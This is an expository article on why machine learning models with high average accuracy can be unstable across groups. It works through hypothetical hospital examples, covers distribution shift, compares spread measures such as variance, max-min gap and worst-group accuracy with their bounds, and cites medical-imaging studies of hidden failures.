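# Accuracy versus robustness in machine learning: why accurate models can be unstable, and how to measure it

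## What average accuracy measures and what it leaves out

A machine learning model's accuracy is the share of cases it gets right, and its robustness is how well that share holds up when circumstances change. A model can be high in one and low in the other. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, defines accuracy as closeness to the true values and robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST adds that the two can be in tension.

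The difference between accuracy and robustness is easiest to see in a classifier, a program that assigns an input, such as a chest X-ray, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "enlarged heart" or "no enlarged heart". It learns from training data, a large collection of examples with the correct answers (labels) attached. To measure how well it learned, developers run it on a test set, which is made up of examples held back from training. Average accuracy is the fraction of test examples it classifies correctly.

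NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test set, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most people who quote an accuracy figure want to make a claim about generalized accuracy, but the figure supports that claim only if the mix of cases in the test set resembles the mix they care about.

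That mix matters because of a small piece of arithmetic. Divide the test set into groups, where a group (or slice) is a subset of cases that share a stated property: the same hospital, the same age band, the same label. If group g contains n_g cases and the model gets a fraction a_g of them right, it earns n_g × a_g correct answers there. Add these up over all the groups, divide by the total number of cases n, and write s_g = n_g / n for each group's share:

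average accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + s_G a_G

An average accuracy always depends on the model, through the accuracies a_g, and on the test set, through the shares s_g. The shares reflect how many cases of each kind someone happened to collect, so they are the same for every model tested on that set.

The identity holds for any way of dividing the cases, including by their correct answer. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier trained to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, and tested on 22,281 chest X-rays. It was right on 87% of them, but it detected only 47% of the enlarged hearts (its sensitivity), while it correctly ruled out the condition in 94% of the other images (its specificity). By the identity, these figures imply that roughly 15% of the images showed an enlarged heart, so a program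 that always answered "no" would have scored about 85%.

### Four hospitals

To see how the shares matter, suppose that four hospitals supply the test cases for two diagnostic classifiers, A and B. Hospital 1 is large and Hospital 4 is tiny.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 | Hospital 4 | Average, actual shares | Average, equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% | | |
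| Model A, accuracy | 98% | 92% | 75% | 60% | 94.2% | 81.3% |
| Model B, accuracy | 93% | 92% | 91% | 90% | 92.6% | 91.5% |

Model A's average accuracy is 0.70 × 98 + 0.20 × 92 + 0.08 × 75 + 0.02 × 60 = 94.2. Over 10,000 patients in these proportions, A makes 580 errors and B makes 742, so A is more accurate on this test set. But at Hospital 4, A gets 80 of 200 patients wrong, while B gets 20 wrong. Those 60 extra errors lower A's average by only 0.6 percentage points, because 70% of the patients come from Hospital 1 and only 2% from Hospital 4.

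If each hospital had an equal share of cases, the ranking would reverse, with A at 81.3% and B at 91.5%. Both averages for A are correct. The original average is the probability that A is right about a patient drawn from the current mix of cases, and the equal-share average is the probability that it is right about a patient from a hospital picked at random. A much smaller shift would be enough to make the models tie. This would happen if Hospital 1's share fell from 70% of cases to about 63%, and Hospitals 3 and 4 made up the difference in their current ratio of four to one.

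Real data can be far more lopsided than this. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, assembled twelve datasets for studying rare groups. In one of them, a collection of chest X-rays from several sites, the largest group made up 88.5% of the training images and the smallest made up 0.2% (574 of 338,134). In a test set with the same mix, a model could misclassify every image from the smallest group and lose only about 0.2 percentage points of average accuracy.

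The same dependence appears outside medicine. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists the sample of tasks and their mix of difficulties among the factors that change how AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) rank. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) want researchers who replace survey participants with language models to report results for each subgroup, because the models can match participants well overall but poorly represent the people a decision affects most.

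### When the data change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained or tested a model and the data it meets in use. Statisticians sort shifts by which part of the data changes. Write X for the input and Y for the correct label. P(X) then describes how often each sort of input occurs, P(Y) how often each label occurs, and P(Y|X) how likely each label is for a given input. As *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sets it out, the joint distribution splits in two ways:

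P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

In covariate shift, the input distribution P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The brightness and contrast of the images change, but the correct label for a pedestrian does not.

In label shift, the frequency of the labels, P(Y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each label, P(X|Y), stays the same. Medical diagnosis is a natural example because, as the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* points out, diseases cause symptoms. A disease can become twice as common without looking any different on a scan. If the cardiomegaly classifier is used in a clinic where 30% of images show an enlarged heart instead of 15%, its accuracy drops from 87% to about 80%,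 even if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label, P(Y|X). It is probably the hardest of the three to adapt to, because P(Y|X) is what a classifier tries to learn. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that learned in 2020 to predict COVID-19 from symptoms such as a dry cough and loss of smell. By late 2022 the virus had mutated and those symptoms were less common among the infected. The paper classifies this as label shift, but it fits concept shift better because the relation between symptoms and infection had changed.

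Subpopulation shift is the change that the four hospitals illustrate. The groups stay the same and only their shares move. Yang and colleagues write the original data as a mixture of group distributions P_g with one set of weights, and the new data as a mixture of the same P_g with another set. Since cases within each group look as they did before, the accuracies a_g stay fixed too. Anyone who has the per-group accuracies can therefore work out the new average in advance, apart from sampling error, by putting the new shares into the identity. (Label shift is the special case in which the groups are the labels, which is why the clinic calculation above worked.)

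A model's accuracy at a new hospital is unknown until it is tested there. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), an early and influential collection of real-world distribution shifts, separates this situation from one in which every group appears in the training data. In one of its tasks, a model detects tumour tissue in slides from a hospital that contributed no training data. In another, a model classifies land use from satellite images of regions that all appear in the training data, though Africa supplies far fewer images than the Americas. One model in the land-use task correctly classified 55.3% of test images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa.

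How much performance a model will lose at a new site is hard to predict. The review *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* reports a model whose AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.67 at an outside hospital, then recovered to 0.74 after further training on local data. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Label shift alone does not change AUROC, so a difference in how common the disease is cannot by itself explain the drop. At three Dutch hospitals, *ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* found that a model from another hospital trailed the local one by 0.3 to 6.8 percentage points of AUROC, depending on which hospital supplied the model and which used it.

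In practice, several kinds of shift tend to occur together, and the right correction depends on which ones are present. According to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), a correction designed for label shift may make a model drastically worse if the actual shift was in the images.

### Robustness to a stated set of conditions

Because data can change in so many ways, "this model is robust" is an incomplete claim. Freiesleben and Grote define robustness using four parts: a target, which should stay stable; a modifier, which varies; a domain, which lists the changes to the modifier that count; and a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable change in the target. The target is robust if no change within the domain moves it by more than the tolerance.

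In the four-hospital example, the target is accuracy, the modifier is the hospital, the domain is these four hospitals, and the tolerance is five percentage points either side of the model's overall average. Model B passes because its worst result, 90%, is 2.6 points below its average. Model A fails because its worst result, 60%, is 34 points below its average. With a tolerance of two points, Model B would fail too. The test doesn't show whether Model B would pass at a fifth hospital, because the domain includes only these four.

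A condition is any circumstance under which someone measures performance separately. Most research on robustness concerns one of four sets of conditions. The set discussed so far is groups and sites, such as hospitals, regions, age bands and individual users.

Natural corruptions are accidental damage to the input, such as blur, noise or bad light. Freiesleben and Grote describe a field study in Thailand of a model that had matched certified ophthalmologists at diagnosing diabetic eye disease. In the clinics, poor lighting prevented it from grading many of the photographs.

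To find an adversarial change, someone deliberately searches, within a fixed size limit, for an alteration that makes the model fail. Accuracy measured on such changes is therefore near the worst case, not what the model would achieve under ordinary difficult conditions. Adversarial noise too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier label moles as malignant tumours with high confidence.

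Language models and agents may answer the same question differently when a user rephrases it or asks it again, so rewordings and repeated runs matter most for them. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 easy questions, grouped into families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when a family counted only if the model got all four variants right on four runs each. For agents, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, add faults in the agent's environment, such as a software tool that times out or a database that returns its fields in a different order.

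Doing well on one of these sets is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. Koh and colleagues cited earlier work in which models that coped with corrupted images still did badly on images from a different dataset. They also cited a method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently reduced it on satellite images.

Robustness is also no substitute for accuracy. A hypothetical model C that is right 55% of the time at each of the four hospitals is perfectly robust across them on Freiesleben and Grote's definition, whatever the tolerance, but it is close to worthless. A hypothetical model D scores 99% at Hospitals 1, 2 and 3 but 50% at Hospital 4, which is no better than a coin toss on a yes-or-no question. D has the highest average of the four models, 98.0%, but Hospital 4 should not use it. Measures of spread, such as the variance of the per-group accuracies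 or the gap between the best and worst group, would reveal D's failure at Hospital 4, but C would get the best possible score of zero on both.

Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues note that accuracy alone cannot distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails just as often but at random. If both succeed 80% of the time, a user can learn which tasks not to give the first, but has to check everything the second does. Even a less accurate agent can be more dependable on the tasks it can do.

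Equal accuracy across groups is not necessarily the right goal, because some groups contain harder cases. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that even a model that does as well as possible for every group will not generally score the same on all of them. The Dutch hospitals appear to be an example, since models trained on each hospital's own patients still ranged from 70.9% to 76.5% in AUROC.

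## Variance, max-min gap and worst-group accuracy

Per-group accuracies are easy to compare by eye for four hospitals and two models, but not for forty groups and several hundred models, so people summarize each model's results in one or two numbers. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, collected the formulas that research papers and software tools use for this. The table applies the main ones to Models A and B from the four-hospital example. K is the number of groups, a_g is the accuracy on group g, and m is the equal-weight mean.

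| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight mean | m = (a₁ + … + a_K) / K | 81.3% | 91.5% |
| Worst-group accuracy | min a_g | 60% | 90% |
| Max-min gap | max a_g − min a_g | 38 points | 3 points |
| Max-min ratio | max a_g / min a_g | 1.63 | 1.03 |
| Largest deviation | largest distance of any a_g from m | 21.3 points | 1.5 points |
| Mean absolute deviation | average distance of the a_g from m | 13.8 points | 1.0 point |
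| Between-group variance | V = [(a₁ − m)² + … + (a_K − m)²] / K | 221.7 | 1.25 |
| Standard deviation | √V | 14.9 points | 1.1 points |

The equal-weight mean and the worst-group accuracy measure how accurate the model is (level), while all the other rows measure how much its accuracy differs between groups (spread).

Model A's variance is the average of the squared differences between each hospital's accuracy and the mean of 81.25%. The four differences are 16.75, 10.75, −6.25 and −21.25 points. Variance is measured in squared percentage points, which are hard to picture, but its square root, the standard deviation, is in percentage points.

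Lum and colleagues divide by K − 1 instead of K. This is the usual choice when the groups are a sample from a larger population, such as four hospitals out of four hundred, and the aim is to estimate the variance in that population. Dividing by K gives the variance of the observed groups themselves. With four groups, Model A's standard deviation is 14.9 points when dividing by K and 17.2 when dividing by K − 1, but with a hundred groups the two results would differ by only half a percent.

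The names of these metrics vary more than their formulas. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (2023) uses "max-gap fairness" for the largest deviation of any group from a weighted average, which differs from the max-min gap. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the equal-weight mean of the group accuracies "adjusted accuracy", because it equals the accuracy a model would have on a test set with the same number of cases from every group.

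Variance also comes in a second version, which weights each group by its share of the cases and measures distances from the average accuracy, ā:

V_s = s₁(a₁ − ā)² + … + s_K(a_K − ā)²

The share-weighted variance is 64.0 for Model A and 0.52 for Model B, which correspond to standard deviations of 8.0 and 0.7 points. Model A looks much steadier here than under equal weighting because 90% of the patients attend hospitals where it does well. The equal-weight variance describes how accuracy varies from one hospital to another, while the share-weighted variance describes how much of that variation the current patients encounter.

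### What each measure guarantees

Variance, the max-min gap and worst-group accuracy are useful mainly because each gives a different bound on the new average accuracy when a subpopulation shift changes the group shares from s_g to t_g.

Worst-group accuracy gives the simplest guarantee. Any average of the a_g is at least as large as the smallest of them, so whatever the mix of patients from these four hospitals, Model A's average accuracy can't fall below 60% and Model B's can't fall below 90%. No stronger guarantee is possible, because the average equals the worst-group accuracy when every patient comes from the worst group. Doing well under the least favourable mix is therefore the same as doing well on the worst group, and Yang and colleagues use this equivalence to define the goal of their benchmark.

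That mix is usually far-fetched. Few people expect all their patients to come from Hospital 4 next year. For a more moderate change, one needs a way to say how far the shares have moved, and the total variation distance is the most intuitive:

d = ½ (|t₁ − s₁| + … + |t_K − s_K|)

This is the fraction of cases that would have to switch groups to turn the old mix into the new one. Each switch changes the expected result by at most the difference between the best and the worst group. Therefore

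|change in average accuracy| ≤ d × max-min gap

When the shares become equal, Hospital 1's share falls by 45 percentage points and the others rise by 5, 17 and 23, so d = 0.45. Model A's accuracy can therefore fall by at most 0.45 × 38 = 17.1 points, and it actually falls by 12.95. For Model B, the maximum is 1.35 points and the actual fall is 1.08. Model A loses less than the maximum because only part of the share lost by Hospital 1 goes to the model's worst hospital. Its average accuracy across the hospitals that gain share, weighted by how much each gains, is 69.2%, compared with 60% at the worst one.

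*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) proves the same bound for average loss, of which the error rate is a special case. It also shows that the exact change in average loss is the bound multiplied by an "alignment factor" between −1 and 1, which is positive when cases move towards groups with higher loss. For Model A in the example, the factor is 0.76. When there are only two groups and their losses differ, the factor is always 1 or −1, so the size of the change equals the bound.

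With only d and the gap, though, we can tell how much accuracy might change but not in which direction. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, illustrates this with two shifts of the same total variation distance applied to the same classifier. Accuracy drops under the shift that moves cases into the region where the classifier makes mistakes, and holds steady or improves under the one that moves cases out of it.

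The bound also applies to the difference in accuracy between two models, which is often what a buyer wants to know. Model A beats Model B by 5 points at Hospital 1, ties at Hospital 2, and trails by 16 and 30 points at Hospitals 3 and 4. The max-min gap of this difference is 35 points, and A's overall lead is 1.62 points. Dividing the lead by the gap gives 0.046, so A stays ahead as long as fewer than 4.6% of cases switch hospitals, a narrow margin for a choice between two medical products. If 4.6% switch from Hospital 1 to Hospital 4, the models tie.

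Variance leads to a second bound, with a different distance between the mixes:

χ² = (t₁ − s₁)²/s₁ + … + (t_K − s_K)²/s_K

|change in average accuracy| ≤ √χ² × √V_s

This χ² is the chi-squared distance. The proof uses the fact that the changes in share add up to zero. Subtracting ā from every accuracy therefore makes no difference, and the change in average accuracy is the sum of (t_g − s_g)(a_g − ā). Each term is the product of (t_g − s_g)/√s_g and √s_g (a_g − ā). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum is at most the root of the summed squares of the first factor, which is √χ², times the root of the summed squares of the second, which is √V_s. Statisticians call this result the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins inequality, and *Novel Change of Measure Inequalities with Applications to PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (Ohnishi and Honorio, 2020) states it for any pair of probability distributions.

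Here are both bounds for three new mixes, with the fall in average accuracy in percentage points:

| New shares, Hospitals 1 to 4 | Model | Actual fall | Gap bound | Variance bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | A | 12.95 | 17.10 | 14.55 |
| | B | 1.08 | 1.35 | 1.32 |
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 100% | A | 34.20 | 37.24 | 55.98 |
| | B | 2.58 | 2.94 | 5.07 |
| 64.68%, 20.88%, 11.07%, 3.37% | A | 1.28 | 2.02 | 1.28 |
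| | B | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Neither bound is always better. When every patient comes from Hospital 4, the variance bound is nearly useless, because the chi-squared distance divides by each hospital's old share. Hospital 4 goes from 2% of cases to all of them, which contributes 48 of the total of 49. For small drifts the variance bound is usually sharper, and for Model A it is exact in the last mix. *DARC* (2026), a paper on language-model alignment, derives the inequality and shows that it is exact when each group's share changes by a percentage proportional to how far the group lies from the average. The last mix was chosen to meet this condition for Model A. Each hospital's share grows by 2% of its old value for every point by which A's accuracy there falls short of 94.2, and shrinks at the same rate where A does better.

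The share-weighted standard deviation can therefore serve as a measure of sensitivity to small changes in the mix of groups. *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives* (2016) applies the same idea to the losses on individual training examples. Guarding against small chi-squared shifts is roughly the same as minimising the average loss plus a multiple of the losses' standard deviation.

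All three guarantees hold only if the accuracy within each group stays the same, so they don't cover a fifth hospital or a new scanner at Hospital 2. They also apply to true accuracies. Measured accuracies contain sampling error, which tends to exaggerate the spread.

### How variance and gap constrain each other

A report that gives only one measure of spread still says something about the others. For K groups, with the variance computed by dividing by K,

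gap² / (2K) ≤ V ≤ gap² / 4

The left side follows from the best and worst groups alone. They differ by the gap, so the sum of their squared distances from the mean is at least gap²/2, with equality when the mean is halfway between them. Including the other groups can't make the sum smaller, so dividing by K gives the lower bound, gap²/(2K). This bound goes back to a 1918 paper by Nagy, and *Remark On Variance Bounds* (Sharma, 2017) gives a short proof.

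The right side is Popoviciu's inequality. Every accuracy lies within half a gap of the midpoint between the best and worst, so the average squared distance from that midpoint is at most gap²/4. The average squared distance from the mean, which is the variance, is no larger.

Model A has a gap of 38 points across four hospitals, so its variance must be between 180.5 and 361, and it is actually 221.7. The standard deviation must therefore be between 13.4 and 19 points, so with four groups it adds little information beyond the gap. The range widens with more groups. With a gap of 30 points across a hundred groups, the standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.1 to 15 points.

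Because of this slack, the two measures can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose Model E scores 90% on nine groups and 60% on a tenth, while Model F scores 90% on five groups and 68% on the other five.

| | Equal-weight mean | Worst group | Max-min gap | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 87% | 60% | 30 points | 81 | 9 points |
| Model F | 79% | 68% | 22 points | 121 | 11 points |

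Model E has the larger gap and Model F has the larger variance, so the two measures disagree about which model is less robust. F's variance is the largest possible for its gap, because half its groups are at each extreme. There is no mathematical reason to prefer either ranking. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, points out that the largest gap captures only the worst pair of groups, whereas the variance reflects all of them. A user who is equally likely to belong to any of the ten groups has a one-in-ten chance of getting 60% accuracy from E and an even chance of getting 68% from F. If the law requires at least 65% for everyone, only F is acceptable. If the ten groups are equally large and the aim is to make as few errors as possible, E is better by eight points.

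The mean and standard deviation together also give a lower bound on the worst group's accuracy. By Samuelson's inequality, which Sharma proves in the same paper, none of K values lies more than √(K − 1) standard deviations from their mean. For Model A, this puts the worst hospital at or above 81.25 − √3 × 14.9, or about 55.5%, which is not far below the true 60%. For Model E, the bound is 87 − 3 × 9 = 60%, which is the true value, because the bound is reached when one group is an outlier and the rest are equal. With many groups, the bound becomes too low to be much use. For a hundred groups with the same mean and standard deviation as Model E, it is below zero.

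### How to shrink the gap without helping anyone

Suppose an engineer changes Model A so that its accuracy at Hospital 1 drops from 98% to 92%, and nothing else changes. The gap falls from 38 points to 32, and the standard deviation falls from 14.9 to 13.3. By either measure the model has become more robust, but it makes 420 more errors over 10,000 patients and is no more accurate at Hospital 4.

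Philosophers call this levelling down. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that it is a predictable result of defining fairness as a small difference between groups and then optimising for it. They object to losses that benefit nobody and only equalise the scores, but regard lowering one group's accuracy as a debatable trade-off when it is needed to raise another's. They find levelling down especially hard to defend in medicine, where the better-off group's extra accuracy consists of correct diagnoses. They consider reasons to accept it, including as a means of social change, but conclude that developers rarely collect the evidence that would justify it.

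A fairness method can lower accuracy for the worst-off group as well as for the whole population. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) tested several fairness methods on four prediction tasks built from US census data, such as predicting income. One method, threshold optimisation, gives each group its own cut-off for a positive prediction so that the groups' error rates match. It lowered both overall accuracy and worst-group accuracy by 13.3 points, with groups defined by race and sex together. Plain accuracy can unfairly penalise a method that moves cut-offs, so Tomar repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which counts positive and negative cases equally. The losses were then 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off group.

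This happens because a method that must give all groups the same error rates can use only rates achievable for every group, including the one whose cases the model separates least well. The method can satisfy this constraint by making its performance on the other groups as poor as on that one.

Checking overall accuracy would have revealed most of these problems. When threshold optimisation narrowed a race or sex gap by at least one point, the model stayed within one point of the standard model's accuracy in only 1.7% of cases. Anyone who reported only the gap would have counted the other 98.3% as improvements.

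A gap can also grow while every group gains. *Yielding Fairness* (2026), a paper on ranking systems, gives an example with two groups whose "objection levels", where lower is better, start at 1/2 and 1/4. A selective policy lowers them to 1/3 and 0, which benefits both groups but widens the gap from 1/4 to 1/3. The paper suggests capping each group's level to stop a system from narrowing the gap by harming the better-off group. Similarly, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates that every group must reach.

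Another remedy is to check which groups improved. For face recognition, *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (2026) orders the groups from worst to best under the original model, then counts how many improve under the new one before reaching a group that doesn't. Adapted to use accuracy, this check gives the engineer's change to Model A a score of zero out of four, because Hospital 4, the weakest, didn't improve. If the three weakest hospitals had all improved and Hospital 1 had got worse, the score would be three out of four, and a reader could then ask whether Hospital 1's loss was needed for the other hospitals' gains.

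### Level and scale

Spread alone is a poor guide to quality, since Model C was equally poor at all four hospitals. Even spread and worst-group accuracy together can fail to distinguish a good model from a poor one. A Model G that reversed Model E, with nine groups at 60% and one at 90%, would have the same gap (30 points), standard deviation (9), largest deviation (27) and worst-group accuracy (60%) as E, though E is good for nine groups out of ten and G for only one. Of the measures in the first table, only the equal-weight mean differs between them (87% for E and 63% for G).

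The same difference in accuracy can also matter more at some levels of accuracy than at others. A drop from 99% to 96% quadruples the number of errors, from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100, while a drop from 53% to 50% raises it only from 47 to 50 in 100. Ratios of accuracy don't help, because the ratio is 1.03 for the first drop and 1.06 for the second, which makes the more serious drop look smaller.

Ratios of error rates are better at this, but a small change in the lowest error rate can alter them greatly. Model A's error rates at the four hospitals are 2%, 8%, 25% and 40%, so the ratio of worst to best is 20. If its error rate at Hospital 1 dropped to 0.5%, the ratio would rise to 80, though the gap would grow only from 38 percentage points to 39.5. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tests how often models wrongly match the faces of two different people, warns about this instability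 and also divides the worst error rate by the geometric mean of all of them. For Model A, that ratio would rise only from 3.6 to 5.0. It is undefined when any group has no errors, because the geometric mean is then zero.

A high mean also limits how much accuracy can vary between groups. If the equal-weight mean over ten groups is 98%, the ten error rates add up to 20 points, so no group can be below 80% and the gap can't exceed 20 points. At a mean of 50%, the gap could be as large as 100 points. When a model is more accurate than its predecessor and has a smaller gap, part of the reduction may simply result from the higher mean.

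The highest of several group losses is always above their mean unless all the losses are equal, which benchmark papers sometimes overlook. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) measures the loss of several language models on 24 groups of users and subtracts the mean loss from the highest. It reports a positive difference for every model and task, and takes this as a reason to optimise for the worst group. The size of the difference is better evidence than its sign. In consumer finance, for example, the difference for the model Llama 4 Scout was 0.607 on one quality measure and 0.624 on another. To judge whether these differences are large, a reader also needs the mean loss.

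### Choosing a measure for a decision

Average accuracy is the right measure when you know the mix of cases and want the fewest errors. A health service that will keep sending 70% of its patients to Hospital 1, and that counts every misdiagnosis equally, should prefer Model A. The equal-weight mean suits decisions where every group counts the same regardless of size, such as when a vendor wants to know how well its product will work at a typical customer's site.

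Worst-group accuracy is the natural choice when every group must meet a minimum standard, or when nobody can predict the future mix of groups. Minimax training tries to raise it, but researchers often need a substitute. Pan and colleagues base their theory on the equal-weight mean because the slope of the minimum changes abruptly when a different group becomes the worst.

Tomar points out that two audits can report the same worst-group accuracy even when the worst group differs. In the four-hospital example, 60% accuracy at Hospital 4 affects 200 patients in 10,000, but 60% at Hospital 1 would affect 7,000, so the report should name the group. High worst-group accuracy can also hide other errors. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. If the worst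 group consists of sick patients, a model can do better on it by labelling more people sick, which also increases false alarms.

The max-min gap suits a rule about equal treatment, such as "no two sites may differ by more than five points", and it puts an upper bound on the accuracy lost to a shift of known size. The equal-weight standard deviation is more informative when there are many groups and no single one is of special interest. The share-weighted version is better for monitoring gradual drift in the mix. The largest deviation from the mean identifies outliers, but its sign matters because the outlier may be a group on which the model does unusually well, as with Model G.

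Yang and colleagues' experiments in picking models without group labels give some evidence on whether to select for a high minimum or a small spread. They chose when to stop each training run by overall accuracy or by accuracy on each class, then measured how far worst-group accuracy fell below the best that any stopping point would have given. Over six datasets, the average shortfall was 15.0 points when they stopped at the highest overall accuracy, 2.7 at the smallest difference between classes, and 1.8 at the highest worst-class accuracy. The last two are close, given how much the results varied, but both are far better than the first. Selecting for a small spread thus worked nearly as well in these experiments as selecting for a high minimum, even though a model that is equally bad on every class would have no spread at all.

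A measure of spread should therefore always be reported with at least one accuracy level, and preferably two. The mean alone would be misleading in a simulation by Kim and colleagues, where two of the four groups made up 90% of the training data. A model for tabular data had an equal-weight mean accuracy of about 66% but a worst-group accuracy of about 31%. A report on Model A could give its accuracy as 94.2% on the current mix of patients, 81.3% with the four hospitals weighted equally, and 60% at Hospital 4, with a standard deviation of 14.9 points between hospitals (dividing by four). A doctor at Hospital 4 could reject the model based on the 60% figure alone.

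## Choosing the conditions to compare

Model A's 38-point gap is a gap between hospitals. If the same patients were grouped by age instead, the same predictions might give a gap of 5 points or 60. Variance and worst-group accuracy also depend on how the patients are grouped.

A coarse division can hide a failure completely. Suppose a hospital tests a model on equal numbers of younger men, older men, younger women and older women:

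| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 95% | 75% | 85% |
| 60 and over | 75% | 95% | 85% |
| All ages | 85% | 85% | 85% |

There is no gap by sex or age alone, but the four combined groups differ by 20 points. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, found a similar pattern in a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either attribute alone.

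Splitting a group in two can never shrink the max-min gap, because the group's accuracy is the weighted average of its parts' accuracies, so one part must be at or below that average and the other at or above it. The share-weighted variance can't fall either, but the equal-weight variance can. If Hospital 1 reported its results as ten separate wards, each at 98%, Model A's equal-weight standard deviation would drop from 14.9 points to 11.3, even though no predictions changed. Measures of spread are therefore comparable only if they use the same groups.

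*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) shows how much a finer division can reveal. Kale and Bajwa gave 6,048 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays to models that take both images and text. The questions covered seven findings, including pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the correct answer was "yes" for exactly half of the questions.

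| Accuracy on | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 69.8% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 51.8% |
| Questions about pneumothorax | 66.3% | 76.7% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Images that show a pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0% | 0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL missed all 432 collapsed lungs, though their overall accuracy was already close to chance. MedGemma is more worrying for anyone who chooses a model by average accuracy, because it had the highest average but missed 62% of the collapsed lungs, compared with 33% for Lingshu. These failures did not show up when Kale and Bajwa divided the questions by the patient's sex or age. They found no significant differences between those groups, although their test could reliably detect only gaps of about five points or more.

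Dividing the data even more finely can reveal further weaknesses. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with an overall AUROC of 0.87. Its AUROC was 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on those without. A chest drain is the usual treatment, so the model was weakest on untreated patients, who are in the most danger. This didn't show in the overall AUROC because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

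Newer models have shown the same weakness. *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (2025) tested large pretrained models on small pneumothoraces. When the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of each model, none did better than guessing on images without a chest tube. Retraining the models themselves improved the results significantly.

### Recorded attributes, sites and controlled changes

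Most evaluations start with attributes already recorded in the dataset, such as age, sex or diagnosis. Combining them quickly leaves few examples in each group, which increases sampling error. Kale and Bajwa crossed two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and two answers, which made 84 cells of 72 images each. They had to leave out pneumonia because the data contained only five positive cases among men aged 80 or over, and they merged the two oldest age bands.

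Experts can add attributes that nobody recorded. For a hip-fracture model, a radiologist on Oakden-Rayner's team labelled the test images by type of fracture. The model detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. This method requires labels only for the test set, but it misses any category that the expert doesn't think of. The team found the chest-drain problem when a radiologist reviewed the chest X-ray model's mistakes and noticed how many of the missed cases had no drain. Both methods might miss some properties. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that accuracy can also depend on characteristics of the image signal that clinical records don't mention.

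Comparing sites and time periods is useful partly because they also differ in ways that nobody recorded. Two hospitals may differ in their scanners, staff, patients and record-keeping. A buyer can learn from a performance gap between them where a model does badly, but not which difference is responsible. The effects of site and period can also interact. Li and colleagues found that models classifying land use from satellite images had similar accuracy across regions and across years taken separately, but that accuracy differed greatly between combinations of region and year.

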